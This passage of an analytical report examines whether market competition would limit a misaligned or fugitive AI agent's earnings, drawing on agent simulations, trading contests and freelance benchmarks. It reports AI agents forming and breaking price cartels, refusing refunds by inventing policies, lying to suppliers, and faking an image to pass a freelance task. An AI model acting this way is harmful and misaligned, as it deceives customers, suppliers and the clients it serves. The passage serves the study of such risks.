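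Much of the elevenfold spread came from how long the models thought. GPT-5.4 earned seven times as much at high effort as with no reasoning. A rival could buy the same advantage by paying for more computing, and that cost is not deducted from the profits in the table. General capability was a poor guide to earnings. Claude Opus 4.7 made half as much as the older Opus 4.6 at the same effort setting, and Thompson sampling beat nine of the 21 combinations.

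Bazaar supports the claim that a better agent can earn many times more than a worse one when both face the same weak opposition. It is weak evidence about competition between equals, because the scripted sellers never learn what customers want and never improve their products. They also never charge less than $1, so whenever the language model has the best product for a customer, it can charge at least $1 more than its advantage alone would justify and still win. If one of the rivals were a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with the same costs and knowledge of customers, the theory of price competition predicts that the two would undercut each other until nearly all the profit from the customers both could serve was gone, though language models don't always behave as that theory predicts.

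### Markets made up of equals

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran markets in which every trader used the same model. They repeated a 1962 experiment in which the economist Vernon Smith had people trade in a double auction, the system most stock exchanges use. Buyers post what they will pay, sellers post what they will accept, and a trade happens as soon as one side meets the other's price.

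The market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. Each could trade one unit per round and knew only its own limit. Buyers' and sellers' limits both ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so theory predicts six trades at that price. In Smith's experiment, people came close to this within a few rounds. The table shows the fifth and last round. The price spread is how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. The last column gives the share of all possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

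| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price spread | Gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6 | $2.00 | 0% | 100% |
| People (1962) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

None of the three markets fully reached the competitive price. The market with the smallest model came closest, although Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size. Traders running on GPT-5.4 often improved their offers by a single cent without closing the deal. Each round allowed at most 300 turns, or about 14 per trader if nobody traded, so such small steps could easily use up the round. More time might have brought prices closer together.

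These results give some reason to doubt that equally capable agents will quickly compete prices down, but they don't show that agents would stay rich by refusing to. Out of a possible $7.50 a round, GPT-5.4's traders gained an average of about $4.00 over the five rounds, and GPT-5.4 mini's gained about $6.50. Hard bargaining mostly destroyed profit by preventing trades. A less stubborn agent might have done well in the GPT-5.4 market by accepting reasonable offers quickly, but Struski and colleagues did not put different models in the same market.

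As in the theory of price competition, low-cost sellers would still profit at the competitive price. At $2.00, the seller with a limit of $0.75 makes $1.25 and the one with a limit of $2.00 makes nothing.

### What the simulations leave out

All four studies fixed the number of competitors in advance. The Arena usually had four agents, Bazaar had four sellers, and the language-model markets in AI-Work's main comparisons had 10 or 16 agents. In the Arena, agents could go bankrupt but no new ones could enter, so profits could stay at levels that would attract more sellers in a real market. The market would support 11 businesses instead of four if the four agents' combined $5,788 stayed the same and newcomers kept entering until each business earned $500 a year.

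Demand was also largely outside the agents' control. They could compete for the customers or jobs that the simulation supplied, but could not develop a new product or find a market that nobody else had noticed. A more capable or more secretive agent might gain most from opportunities of that kind. None of the studies included an agent that had to hide or pay extra for computing, so they do not test how a fugitive agent would fare against lawful rivals.

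The lack of reinvestment in these experiments matters more than their short runs. Arena agents could spend their takings on stock, but mostly to serve the same customers. In AI-Work and Bazaar, profit was only a score, and a double-auction trader could handle one unit per round however much it had earned, so a modest advantage stayed modest. If one agent's money instead grew by 15% a round and its rivals' by 10%, its wealth relative to theirs would grow about 85-fold over 100 rounds. None of these experiments could have produced such a gap, so the lack of a runaway winner is weak evidence that competition would prevent one.

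## Collusion and broken agreements between AI agents in simulations

The sceptics' argument assumes that agents will undercut one another until any profit they spot is gone. If they keep prices high instead, each agent, including any misaligned one, has money left to reinvest. Economists call it *collusion* when sellers keep prices above the competitive level, and *tacit* collusion when they settle into this pattern without an agreement. A *cartel* is a group of sellers that limits competition among its members to share what a monopolist would earn.

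### How prices can stay high without an agreement

Suppose two agents sell the same job, which costs each of them $1.00 in computing. Customers want 100 jobs a day and always choose the cheaper seller. If both agents charge $2.00, they split the jobs and each makes a profit of $50 a day. Either could charge $1.99, take all 100 jobs and make $99 that day. But if the other agent then sells at $1.00 for a week, neither makes any profit, and the agent that first cut its price has given up $350 to gain $49.

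This works without the agents exchanging messages, as long as each can see the other's prices and expects a price cut to bring retaliation. The agent that retaliates by starting a price war also loses $350, so it must be willing to give up income now to protect income later.

Cheating becomes more tempting as the number of sellers grows. Ten agents charging $2.00 make $10 a day each, and a cheat still makes $99 on its first day. The others would have to sell at cost for nine days to cancel the gain. With 100 agents, it would take more than three months. An agent that expects to lose its server next week has little to fear from a long price war, so a fugitive agent would be an unreliable cartel member.

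### From simple programs to language models

In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude. Each program used Q-learning, keeping a table of how well each price had worked after each combination of prices in the previous period. It tried many prices at random early on and relied more on its table as it learned.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, ran such programs in the same market. The programs' prices settled about 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When Tran and Yu forced one program to cut its price, the other made a cut 1.3 times as large one period later, and the program that cut first lost money overall.

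Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models setting prices also keep them above the competitive level. They inferred that the models punish price cuts, partly from how one firm's price followed its rival's earlier price. Tran and Yu object that prices move together even without punishment. In this market, a seller that maximizes only today's profit responds to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price 29% to 44% as much.

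Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, tested language models in a different kind of market, called a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output sets a single price. The models also chose how much to invest in lowering their costs. They had data on past output, prices and profits but not the rules connecting them. When they played one another, they produced less than competitive firms would, which drove the price up. The highest prices were 200% above the competitive level (triple it) according to the abstract, but 200% of that level (double it) according to the list of findings.

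Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the models were not simply bad at the task, because they chose nearly optimal investments and played well against programs that used competitive strategies. This is reasonable evidence of skill, but it doesn't show that a model would punish a rival that raised its output.

The high prices also depended on the largest firms. In markets with several firms, small ones produced at least about as much as they would under competition, while medium and large ones produced less. Deshpande and Jacobson then made the few largest firms choose the most profitable output given the latest market results. Prices returned to the competitive level, even though language models still ran the other firms. A cartel of AI agents may therefore collapse if a few big sellers refuse to take part.

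### How the set-up changes the price

Whether language models compete can depend on what their operators show them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested this under Bertrand competition, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Two agents kept prices high when each read the full history of recent prices, including its rival's, and named a new price every period. Prices moved towards the competitive level when each agent instead read a summary of past results every 25 periods and assigned a probability to each possible price.

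Bichler and colleagues argue that an agent with a full price history can easily recognise a high price and keep to it. An agent working from a summary mostly learns which prices have recently made money, and tries lower prices when an attempt at a high one fails.

In mixed markets, some agents used a high price as an *anchor*. An agent that saw the full history set a very high price, and an agent that could not see its rival's prices learned to charge somewhat less and still make a good profit. The first agent occasionally cut its price briefly to win customers, then raised it again. Both could keep their prices above cost this way, even though they used different methods and never settled on one price. Differences between agents therefore do not always restore competition, but Bichler and colleagues note that the high prices reached by Q-learning programs depend on how similar the two programs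 are.

The same experiments show how a fast learner can profit from slow ones. Bichler and colleagues ran markets of standard learning programs without language models, and most ended near the competitive price. Markets in which the programs learned only from their own profits took a median of 600,000 periods to get there, or about 14 months at one price change a minute. Language models adapted faster and made money by undercutting these programs while they were still learning. This advantage largely disappeared against programs that used their rivals' prices to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. Two such programs reached the competitive price within 10,000 periods, or about a week at the same pace.

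### Whether agents punish a cheat

A high price is self-sustaining only if rivals respond to undercutting. To test whether they do, Tran and Yu copy a running market, force one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compare its rival's behavior in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers, so any difference comes from the forced cut. For example, if both agents charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63, a rival that matches the cut charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy and still charges 1.81 in the original.

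Tran and Yu used the test on small language models trained by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned higher rewards. The table shows how three versions of one model behaved when each was paired with a copy of itself. On the price scale, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Opponent during training | Price | Share of a rival's 10% cut that the agent matches |
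|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0% |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | 1.17 | 0% |
| A rival that undercuts | 1.16 | 100% |

These results come from one training run of each kind. In self-play, the model learned to add half a unit to its cost, which happened to be close to the competitive markup of 0.47. It still added half a unit when Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, so it had learned a fixed markup rather than how to respond to competition.

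The other two versions charged similar prices and earned the same profits, but a cheat would do much better against one than the other. The model trained against a copying rival had learned to keep its own price high, and it did nothing when another seller undercut it. Every size of cut that Tran and Yu tried was profitable for the cheat. The model trained against an undercutting rival matched the cuts, but this amounted to enforcing the high price in only four of nine training runs. Even in those four, cuts of up to 5% were profitable for the cheat, while cuts of 20% were not.

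No language model learned on its own to start the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival. Starting one would have been profitable, but the models rarely tried it, so they had little chance to learn that it worked. Tran and Yu also tested models that were prompted but not trained for the market. Only one of the nine tested on pricing punished a rival for cheating, and most of those that wrote about price wars never started one.

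High prices between AI agents therefore look fragile, because a rival can easily undercut sellers that overcharge out of habit and take their customers. However, small trained models may be a poor guide to frontier agents. GPT-5.2, the most capable model in the pricing test, was the exception among the prompted models, though only two of its eight sessions looked like a cartel.

### AI traders who hold back

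Traders can also collude. If several know that an asset is underpriced, each one raises the price by buying it, so together they would make more if they all bought less. Winston Dou and colleagues found that Q-learning programs sometimes limit their trading in this way.

Tran and Yu reproduced the cautious trading but found that no threat of retaliation sustained it. Their programs went 86% of the way from competitive to cartel behaviour, yet when one traded more aggressively, it gained and the other never reacted. The caution came from a learning error that Dou and colleagues had already identified. A large order can lose money through bad luck, and after a few such losses a program stops trying large orders.

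In Tran and Yu's two-trader market, the value of holding back and of cheating can be calculated exactly. An order of size *b* per unit of the asset's value earns an average profit proportional to *b*(1 − *λB*), where *B* is both traders' orders combined and *λ* measures how far an order moves the price. The results below are for *λ* fixed at its competitive value, with each trader's competitive profit set at $100.

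| Behaviour | First trader earns | Second trader earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | $100 | $100 | $200 |
| Both hold back | $112.50 | $112.50 | $225 |
| The first cheats while the second holds back | $127 | $84 | $211 |

Cheating earns the first trader about $14 more than holding back would. It costs the second trader about $28, because the cheat's larger order worsens the price for both. The trader that held back ends up poorer than it would have been in open competition.

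Coordinated traders could also profit at outsiders' expense. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports research by Dou and Itay Goldstein in which AI speculators with private information could work together to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising.

### Cartels between vending machines

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, agents can email their rivals, so they can make open agreements and break them. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran with Andon Labs on 20 models. Some models ran a vending machine alone, and others competed in groups of four. In one shared market, three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed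 prices and called this a "declaration of war".

Soltes considers the misconduct in these simulations deliberate. The agents also refused refunds and invented company policies to avoid paying them. They paid a fee for the text they generated, including their reasoning, and to save money, some eventually dismissed most refund requests without reviewing them.

Andon Labs has since run several rounds between newer models, and the worst-behaved model has not reliably won. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which invented competing quotes when it negotiated with suppliers and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded everyone, but it also joined price cartels, so the round doesn't show that an agent can win without colluding.

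A month later, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the next Claude model joined fewer cartels, stopped deceiving others and made less money. Differences between the two models other than this change in behavior could also have reduced its earnings. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in the next round, where it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

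The July round had more broken agreements. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 a bottle for drinks, when the wholesale price was $1.50. Once the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the cut the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol then asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for undercutting. The management accepted complaints throughout the round but never acted on them.

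An example with an invented sales figure shows why such a small cut is worth making. Suppose three machines each sell ten bottles a day at $2.15 and make a daily profit of $6.50. If one cuts its price to $2.14 and gets all 30 sales for a day, it makes $19.20. Once its rivals match the price, it makes $6.40 a day. It gains $12.70 on the first day and loses ten cents a day after that, so it stays ahead for about four months. Matching is too weak a punishment for a one-cent cut, as Tran and Yu found with small cuts in their market. If the agents took turns undercutting by a cent, 65 cuts would bring the price down to cost.

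Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that the model broke 11 truces. It identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements.

Opus 5's best-known score, $11,182, is its average in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the solo test. It came second in the Arena. The table compares solo and Arena balances for the July and September rounds. The July Arena figures are approximate and come from TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising another outlet's article.

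| Round | Model | Alone | In the Arena | Truces broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $7,400 | 2 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $7,000 | 11 |
| July | Kimi K3 | not given | $3,200 | 1 |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | no collusion |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | no collusion |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | no collusion |

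Opus 5 broke far more truces than GPT-5.6 Sol and finished slightly behind it, although it had done better alone. Its rivals may have cooperated with it less because it broke truces. But the margins of error on the two solo scores overlap, and six games are too few to explain a gap of $400. Inc. Russia also reports that the models knew they were in a simulation. They may therefore have treated price-fixing as part of a game.

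The three September competitors finished with a combined total of about $26,600, compared with about $17,600 for the three in July. Better models probably account for much of the difference, but high earnings did not require cartels. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time, two months after Opus 5 had colluded in every game. A developer can apparently change this behaviour quickly, but people running a misaligned agent outside its developer's control might not want to.

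All three September models lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. A lie like this lowers an agent's costs without provoking its rivals, but it gives the agent an advantage only if the rivals don't do the same. Honest agents can still earn more. GPT-6 Astra, which Andon Labs says never lied, has the highest solo score, $15,515.

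### Who gains from a cartel, and who gains from breaking it

Collusion raises every member's return, mostly at customers' expense. If it raised each member's monthly return from 5% to 10%, each would have about 75% more money after a year than under competition, but the members' wealth relative to one another would not change. The higher returns would help misaligned agents as a group grow relative to the human economy.

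Cheating moves money from the other members to the cheat. If two equally wealthy traders would each earn 10% a month by holding back, the profits in the trading example imply that a cheat would earn 11.25% and its victim 7.5%. The cheat's wealth relative to its victim's would grow by about 3.5% a month, so doubling it would take about 20 months of cheating. Few capable rivals would hold back for that long while losing money to the cheat. The cheat could look for new partners under a new name, but an agent without a record is harder to trust.

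New sellers can eliminate a cartel's profit without lowering its price. In the two-agent market, the cartel makes $100 a day at a price of $2.00. Suppose keeping an agent ready for work costs $5 a day, and newcomers also charge $2.00. They keep arriving until 20 agents share the $100, which only covers their costs. Customers still overpay, but none of the agents has anything to reinvest. The pricing markets fixed the number of sellers, as the Arena did, so collusion probably earned more in them than it would where new sellers can enter.

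High prices are most useful to an agent that could not survive competition. The fugitive agent that pays $1.20 for computing loses money when lawful firms push the price of a job down to $1.00. If those firms colluded and charged $1.50, it could join in and make a 25% return. It would still fall behind the lawful firms, which would make 50%, but it could grow.

A small seller outside a cartel can increase its profit faster than the members do if they leave it alone. Suppose a large firm in a Cournot market cuts its output from 100 units to 70 as part of a cartel, and the price rises from $1.00 to $1.20. At a cost of 60 cents a unit, the large firm's profit rises from $40 to $42, or 5%. A small firm with the same cost can keep selling ten units without breaking any agreement, and its profit rises from $4 to $6, or 50%.

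## AI agents trying to earn real money

In a simulation, researchers decide how many agents compete and how much money they can win, but nobody sets these limits in a live market. People have used AI agents to trade with real money, hunt for software bugs and write apps, and researchers have given them freelance projects that clients once paid people to do. The results have mostly been poor. They support the sceptics only where competition caused them, since an unskilled agent would do badly even without rivals.

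### Trading contests

The start-up Nof1 runs Alpha Arena, a public trading contest between language models. In its first season, in autumn 2025, six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrency for just over two weeks. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489. The other four ended with between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the six lost about 30% of their money.

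In the next season, eight models traded American technology shares for two weeks in four separate contests, with $10,000 for each contest. In one contest the models could see how their rivals were doing, and in another they could borrow heavily to take larger positions. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that the models lost about a third of the capital and that only six of the 32 results were profitable.

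Grok 4.20 made four of those six profits, one in each contest, and gained 12% on average, according to ForkLog. The other seven models made a profit twice in 28 attempts and lost about 40% on average. If the six profits had fallen at random among the 32 results, the chance of any model making a profit in all four contests would have been about one in 300. But the contests covered the same fortnight and the same kind of shares, so a model that happened to favour the right companies could have made a profit in all four through a single piece of luck. An earlier version of Grok had lost 58% in the first season.

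A trader that earned 12% every two weeks would double its money in about 12 weeks, and pessimists worry about this kind of growth. Two weeks of trading is too short to tell whether Grok could have sustained that rate.

The contestants almost certainly did not cause one another's losses, because the $320,000 they had between them was far too little to move the share prices of large American technology companies. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, blames the losses on bad timing, badly sized positions and too much trading. In the contest where the models could follow their rivals' results, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418. If each trade involved the whole account and cost 0.05% of it, trading costs would use up about 8% of the money after 158 trades and about half after 1,418.

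The models also traded very differently under the same instructions. In Alpha Arena's latest run, Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini was willing to bet on falling ones, and Qwen was willing to borrow heavily. These results suggest that agents built on different models crowd into the same trades less, though the sceptics' assumption that capable agents see the same opportunities may hold for copies of one model.

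Other contests had similar results. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them, according to Bloomberg. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. Luck alone can easily produce a profitable winner. If eight models each have an independent 30% chance of making a profit, at least one will do so 94% of the time.

Alpha Arena's published results come from models of late 2025, and newer ones may trade better. Intelligent Alpha, a firm whose fund uses language models, tests how well such models predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates. ChatGPT got 68% right for the fourth quarter of 2025, the best score so far, and the firm's head says that models tend to improve with each release. But a correct prediction earns nothing if the share price already reflects it. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (November 2026),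 St. Clair reported that professional traders expected to keep their work for a while, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. These traders' jobs are at stake, and their opinions don't show how recent agents have traded.

### Amateur traders and their agents

Private investors have begun to run AI agents. The Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he thinks about risk, then let it trade a simulated account of $100,000. The agent kept choosing large, safe companies, and he had to push it towards riskier trades. The account gained about 7% in 30 days, compared with about 4.5% for the S&P 500, but fell by as much as 22% along the way. Nesler said that anybody could make such a gain through "dumb luck".

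He later gave the agent about $30 of real money to use on Kalshi, a prediction market. It did very badly at betting on sport. It won about 60% of its bets on the price of Bitcoin but still lost everything. A trader can win most bets and still lose money if the contracts are too expensive. For example, if a contract costs 70 cents and pays $1 when it wins, a trader who wins 60% of the time loses an average of ten cents per contract.

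Claims of large profits are common but hard to trust. One post on X, with 4.7 million views, claimed a 5,860% return in two days on Polymarket. An account operated by another AI agent later pointed out that this was impossible. Several exchanges have nevertheless made it easier for agents to place orders. Exchanges depend on trading volume, so they can profit from agents that lose money.

### Why losing traders are poor evidence

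Competition can remove a trader's edge, but it doesn't explain a loss of 40% in two weeks. A trader with no edge who buys a few ordinary shares and holds them can expect roughly the market's return, minus small costs. Traders who lose much more than the market does have usually traded too often, borrowed too much or had very bad luck.

A trader who never had an edge would lose money whether or not other traders' edges lasted. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) describes a test in which eight leading systems bet on a re-creation of the 2023–24 Premier League season. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money, even though the season was over and new AI gamblers could not have reduced their winnings. To detect whether competition erodes profits, researchers have to find profitable agents and track their profits as rivals arrive. They can do this for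 arbitrage bots with the Polymarket records, but not with the data from the trading contests.

Weak agents may increase the profits of strong ones. In the earlier example based on Grossman and Stiglitz's model, 20 informed traders took $10,000 a month from uninformed ones, just enough to cover their research costs of $500 each. Suppose thousands of careless AI traders join the market and the uninformed now lose $15,000 a month. Each informed trader then takes in $750 and keeps $250 after research costs, until ten more informed traders arrive and eliminate that profit. Adding AI agents to a market therefore increases competition for a skilled agent only if some of the newcomers are also skilled.

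The most successful agents may also be missing from public contests. Bloomberg quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, who knew of no AI trading bot with a lasting edge. He expected that once such strategies work, "you will not hear about it for a while". Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thought the same agents would do better inside a top hedge fund, with its private research and better trade execution. A fugitive agent would have neither, so in that respect its situation may be closer to the public contests than to a fund's trading desk.

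### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do freelance work to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, floor plans, animated adverts and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project was worth $632.60 and took a person almost 29 hours, but the median project was worth $200. Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

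When the index launched, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported success rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

At these rates, failed attempts could cost an agent most of its income, because it pays for computing whether or not the client accepts the work. The testers limited spending to $50 a project, or $150 for Fable 5. The last column shows what each accepted project would cost an agent that always spent the limit.

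| Model | Projects accepted | Spending limit | Cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $949 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $600 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $800 |

If the accepted projects were of average value, Opus 4.8 would make a small profit and the other two would lose money. Actual costs were lower, because the testers set the limits high enough that most projects would not reach them. If Fable 5 spent an average of $75 per attempt, an accepted project would cost it about $475 and earn about $158 in profit, a 33% return. But the accepted projects may have paid less than average, and at the median price of $200 even Fable 5 would lose money.

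The low success rates can only be due to lack of skill, since the agents had no rivals and did not have to win the work. An agent in a real market could choose the kinds of project it does best. If it succeeded half the time on some of them and spent $50 per attempt, each accepted project would cost it $100 on average. But every other agent running on the same model could specialise in the same projects, and they would then bid down the price.

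Agents are also poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its scores for older models matched those of human judges, but it was far too generous to newer models. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, more than twice as many as the human judges did, and almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as they did. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. An agent that cannot tell whether its work is acceptable will send clients a lot of bad work, and its reputation will suffer.

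On the Remote Labor Index, agents' success did not fall as projects got longer, which weakens the suggestion from Stakenborg's cost model that agents will all compete for the same short jobs. Agents finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music. Which jobs agents compete for may depend more on the type of work than on its length.

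The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's work, such as finding clients, working out what they want and getting them to pay. It excludes projects that involve direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that its tasks are also well defined and relatively self-contained.

### Falling pay and falling margins

Demand for some kinds of human freelance work has dropped as AI has spread. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that Upwork's managers saw a clear effect on contracts of $500 or less in the first quarter of 2026. The data firm Vollna examined more than 2.2 million Upwork projects from 2025 and found that postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including drops of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects fell 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market.

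Many of the customers who have left now do the work themselves with a chatbot. An agent selling small jobs would therefore compete with a tool that its customers may already pay for, even if no other agent offered the same service. At least half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index fall into the price range that has lost the most business.

Price also matters more in the work that remains. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers and about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. In the job categories most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Education, job history, client ratings and other signs of skill together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired. The posted hourly rate became more useful,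 and demand shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

This moves the market a little closer to the simplest model of price competition. It should help an agent without a track record, such as a fugitive that keeps changing its name, find work. It also makes charging more than rivals harder for any seller. But the change is only 7.8%, so an established reputation is probably still quite valuable.

None of this shows that AI agents would earn low margins. Suppose a human translator charges $100 for a document, and AI competition pushes the price down to $40. The translator's pay falls by 60%, but an AI agent that spends $1 on computing for the same document still has a margin of 97.5%. Competition between AI sellers would erode that margin only if it pushed the price close to $1. Studies of human workers' pay can therefore find a large fall long before AI sellers have trouble making money.

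Upwork (2026) provides the closest thing to a measure of prices for AI-made work. New contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings rose by about 65%. The sellers were people using AI, and lower pay per contract did not necessarily make them worse off. If a $100 job used to take four hours and now pays $87 but takes two, hourly pay has risen from $25 to $43.50. The 13% fall may also reflect a shift towards smaller contracts.

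Freelancers who did complex work with AI earned 45% more than a year earlier. In established professional fields where experts use AI, the volume of work grew by 72% and earnings by 22%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found larger budgets for AI-related projects. Both companies profit from demand for such work, so they have an interest in presenting it well. But the rise in pay for complex work fits the theory that scarce skills continue to earn higher pay for a while.

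Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said in an interview that clients' AI agents had been posting jobs on the platform that they could not complete themselves, so far without much success (Edgecliffe-Johnson, 2026, *Upwork's CEO on the AI agents that try to hire human workers*). An agent that learned to hire people could take on projects beyond its own abilities, but it would have to pay human rates for part of the work.

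### Bug bounties

Many software projects pay *bug bounties* to outsiders who report security flaws. These bounties look like a good source of income for an AI agent, because the agent can work alone and the project pays for results, but a flood of AI-written reports helped to close at least one well-known programme.

curl, a free tool that transfers data over the internet, ran a bug bounty programme from April 2019 until 31 January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, told The Stack that the programme had uncovered about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards, an average of over $1,100 each. In his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg described the closure as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, fake and AI-generated reports had overwhelmed the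 small security team.

An example with invented costs shows how a reward can attract so many bad reports. If an AI-written report costs 20 cents to produce and the reward for a real flaw is $1,150, a sender makes money on average as long as more than one report in 5,750 succeeds. The project bears most of the cost. Suppose each report takes a reviewer an hour, worth $60. If one report in three is genuine, the project pays $1,330 for each real flaw, including the reward. If one in 40 is genuine, it pays $3,550.

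Rivals therefore eliminated this source of income by using up the reviewers' time until the programme was no longer worth running, rather than by undercutting anyone on price. The reward fell to zero for good and bad reporters alike. Being more capable or more secretive than its rivals would not have protected an agent that depended on this income. A buyer could keep such a market open by charging a deposit or accepting reports only from people with a record of good ones, but an agent that has to hide its identity would find both requirements especially hard to meet.

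When the rewards ended, Stenberg moved the reports from HackerOne, which had hosted the bounty, to the code-sharing site GitHub. A month later, in *curl security moves again* (2026), he called the move a mistake and reversed it, but he did not bring back the bounty. In a later post on daniel.haxx.se, he wrote that the reports had improved, with "AI slop" giving way to "high quality chaos" from around March 2026. People kept sending useful reports without payment, so an agent trying to sell its findings to curl would now compete with a free supply.

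Curl is a single case, and a large company can afford more reviewers than a small volunteer project. If bounties survive elsewhere, better agents may bring a different kind of competition. Many copies of one model searching the same code would often find the same flaws, and where a programme pays only the first person to report a flaw, most copies would earn nothing.

### Software and limited attention

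Software developers have adopted AI faster than most workers, so their output gives an early view of a market where production has become much cheaper. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work unattended.

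| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues argue that the steps people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch, limit how much software gets released. If writing the code takes six weeks of a ten-week project and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes four weeks, so a developer could release at most two and a half times as much software. A misaligned agent working alone would not have to wait for human reviewers, but it would have to check and test the software itself or risk selling something that doesn't work. Demirer and colleagues expect the bottleneck to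 ease as AI takes over more of the later steps.

More apps and browser extensions are being released, but total use of each month's new releases during their first three months has been flat or falling in both Apple's App Store and the Chrome extension store. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and the number of new Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 by mid-2026. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

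A higher failure rate can cancel out a large rise in production. If 21% of 50,000 new apps find a modest audience, 10,500 succeed. If the number of new apps rises to 75,000 but only 14% find one, the number that succeed is still 10,500.

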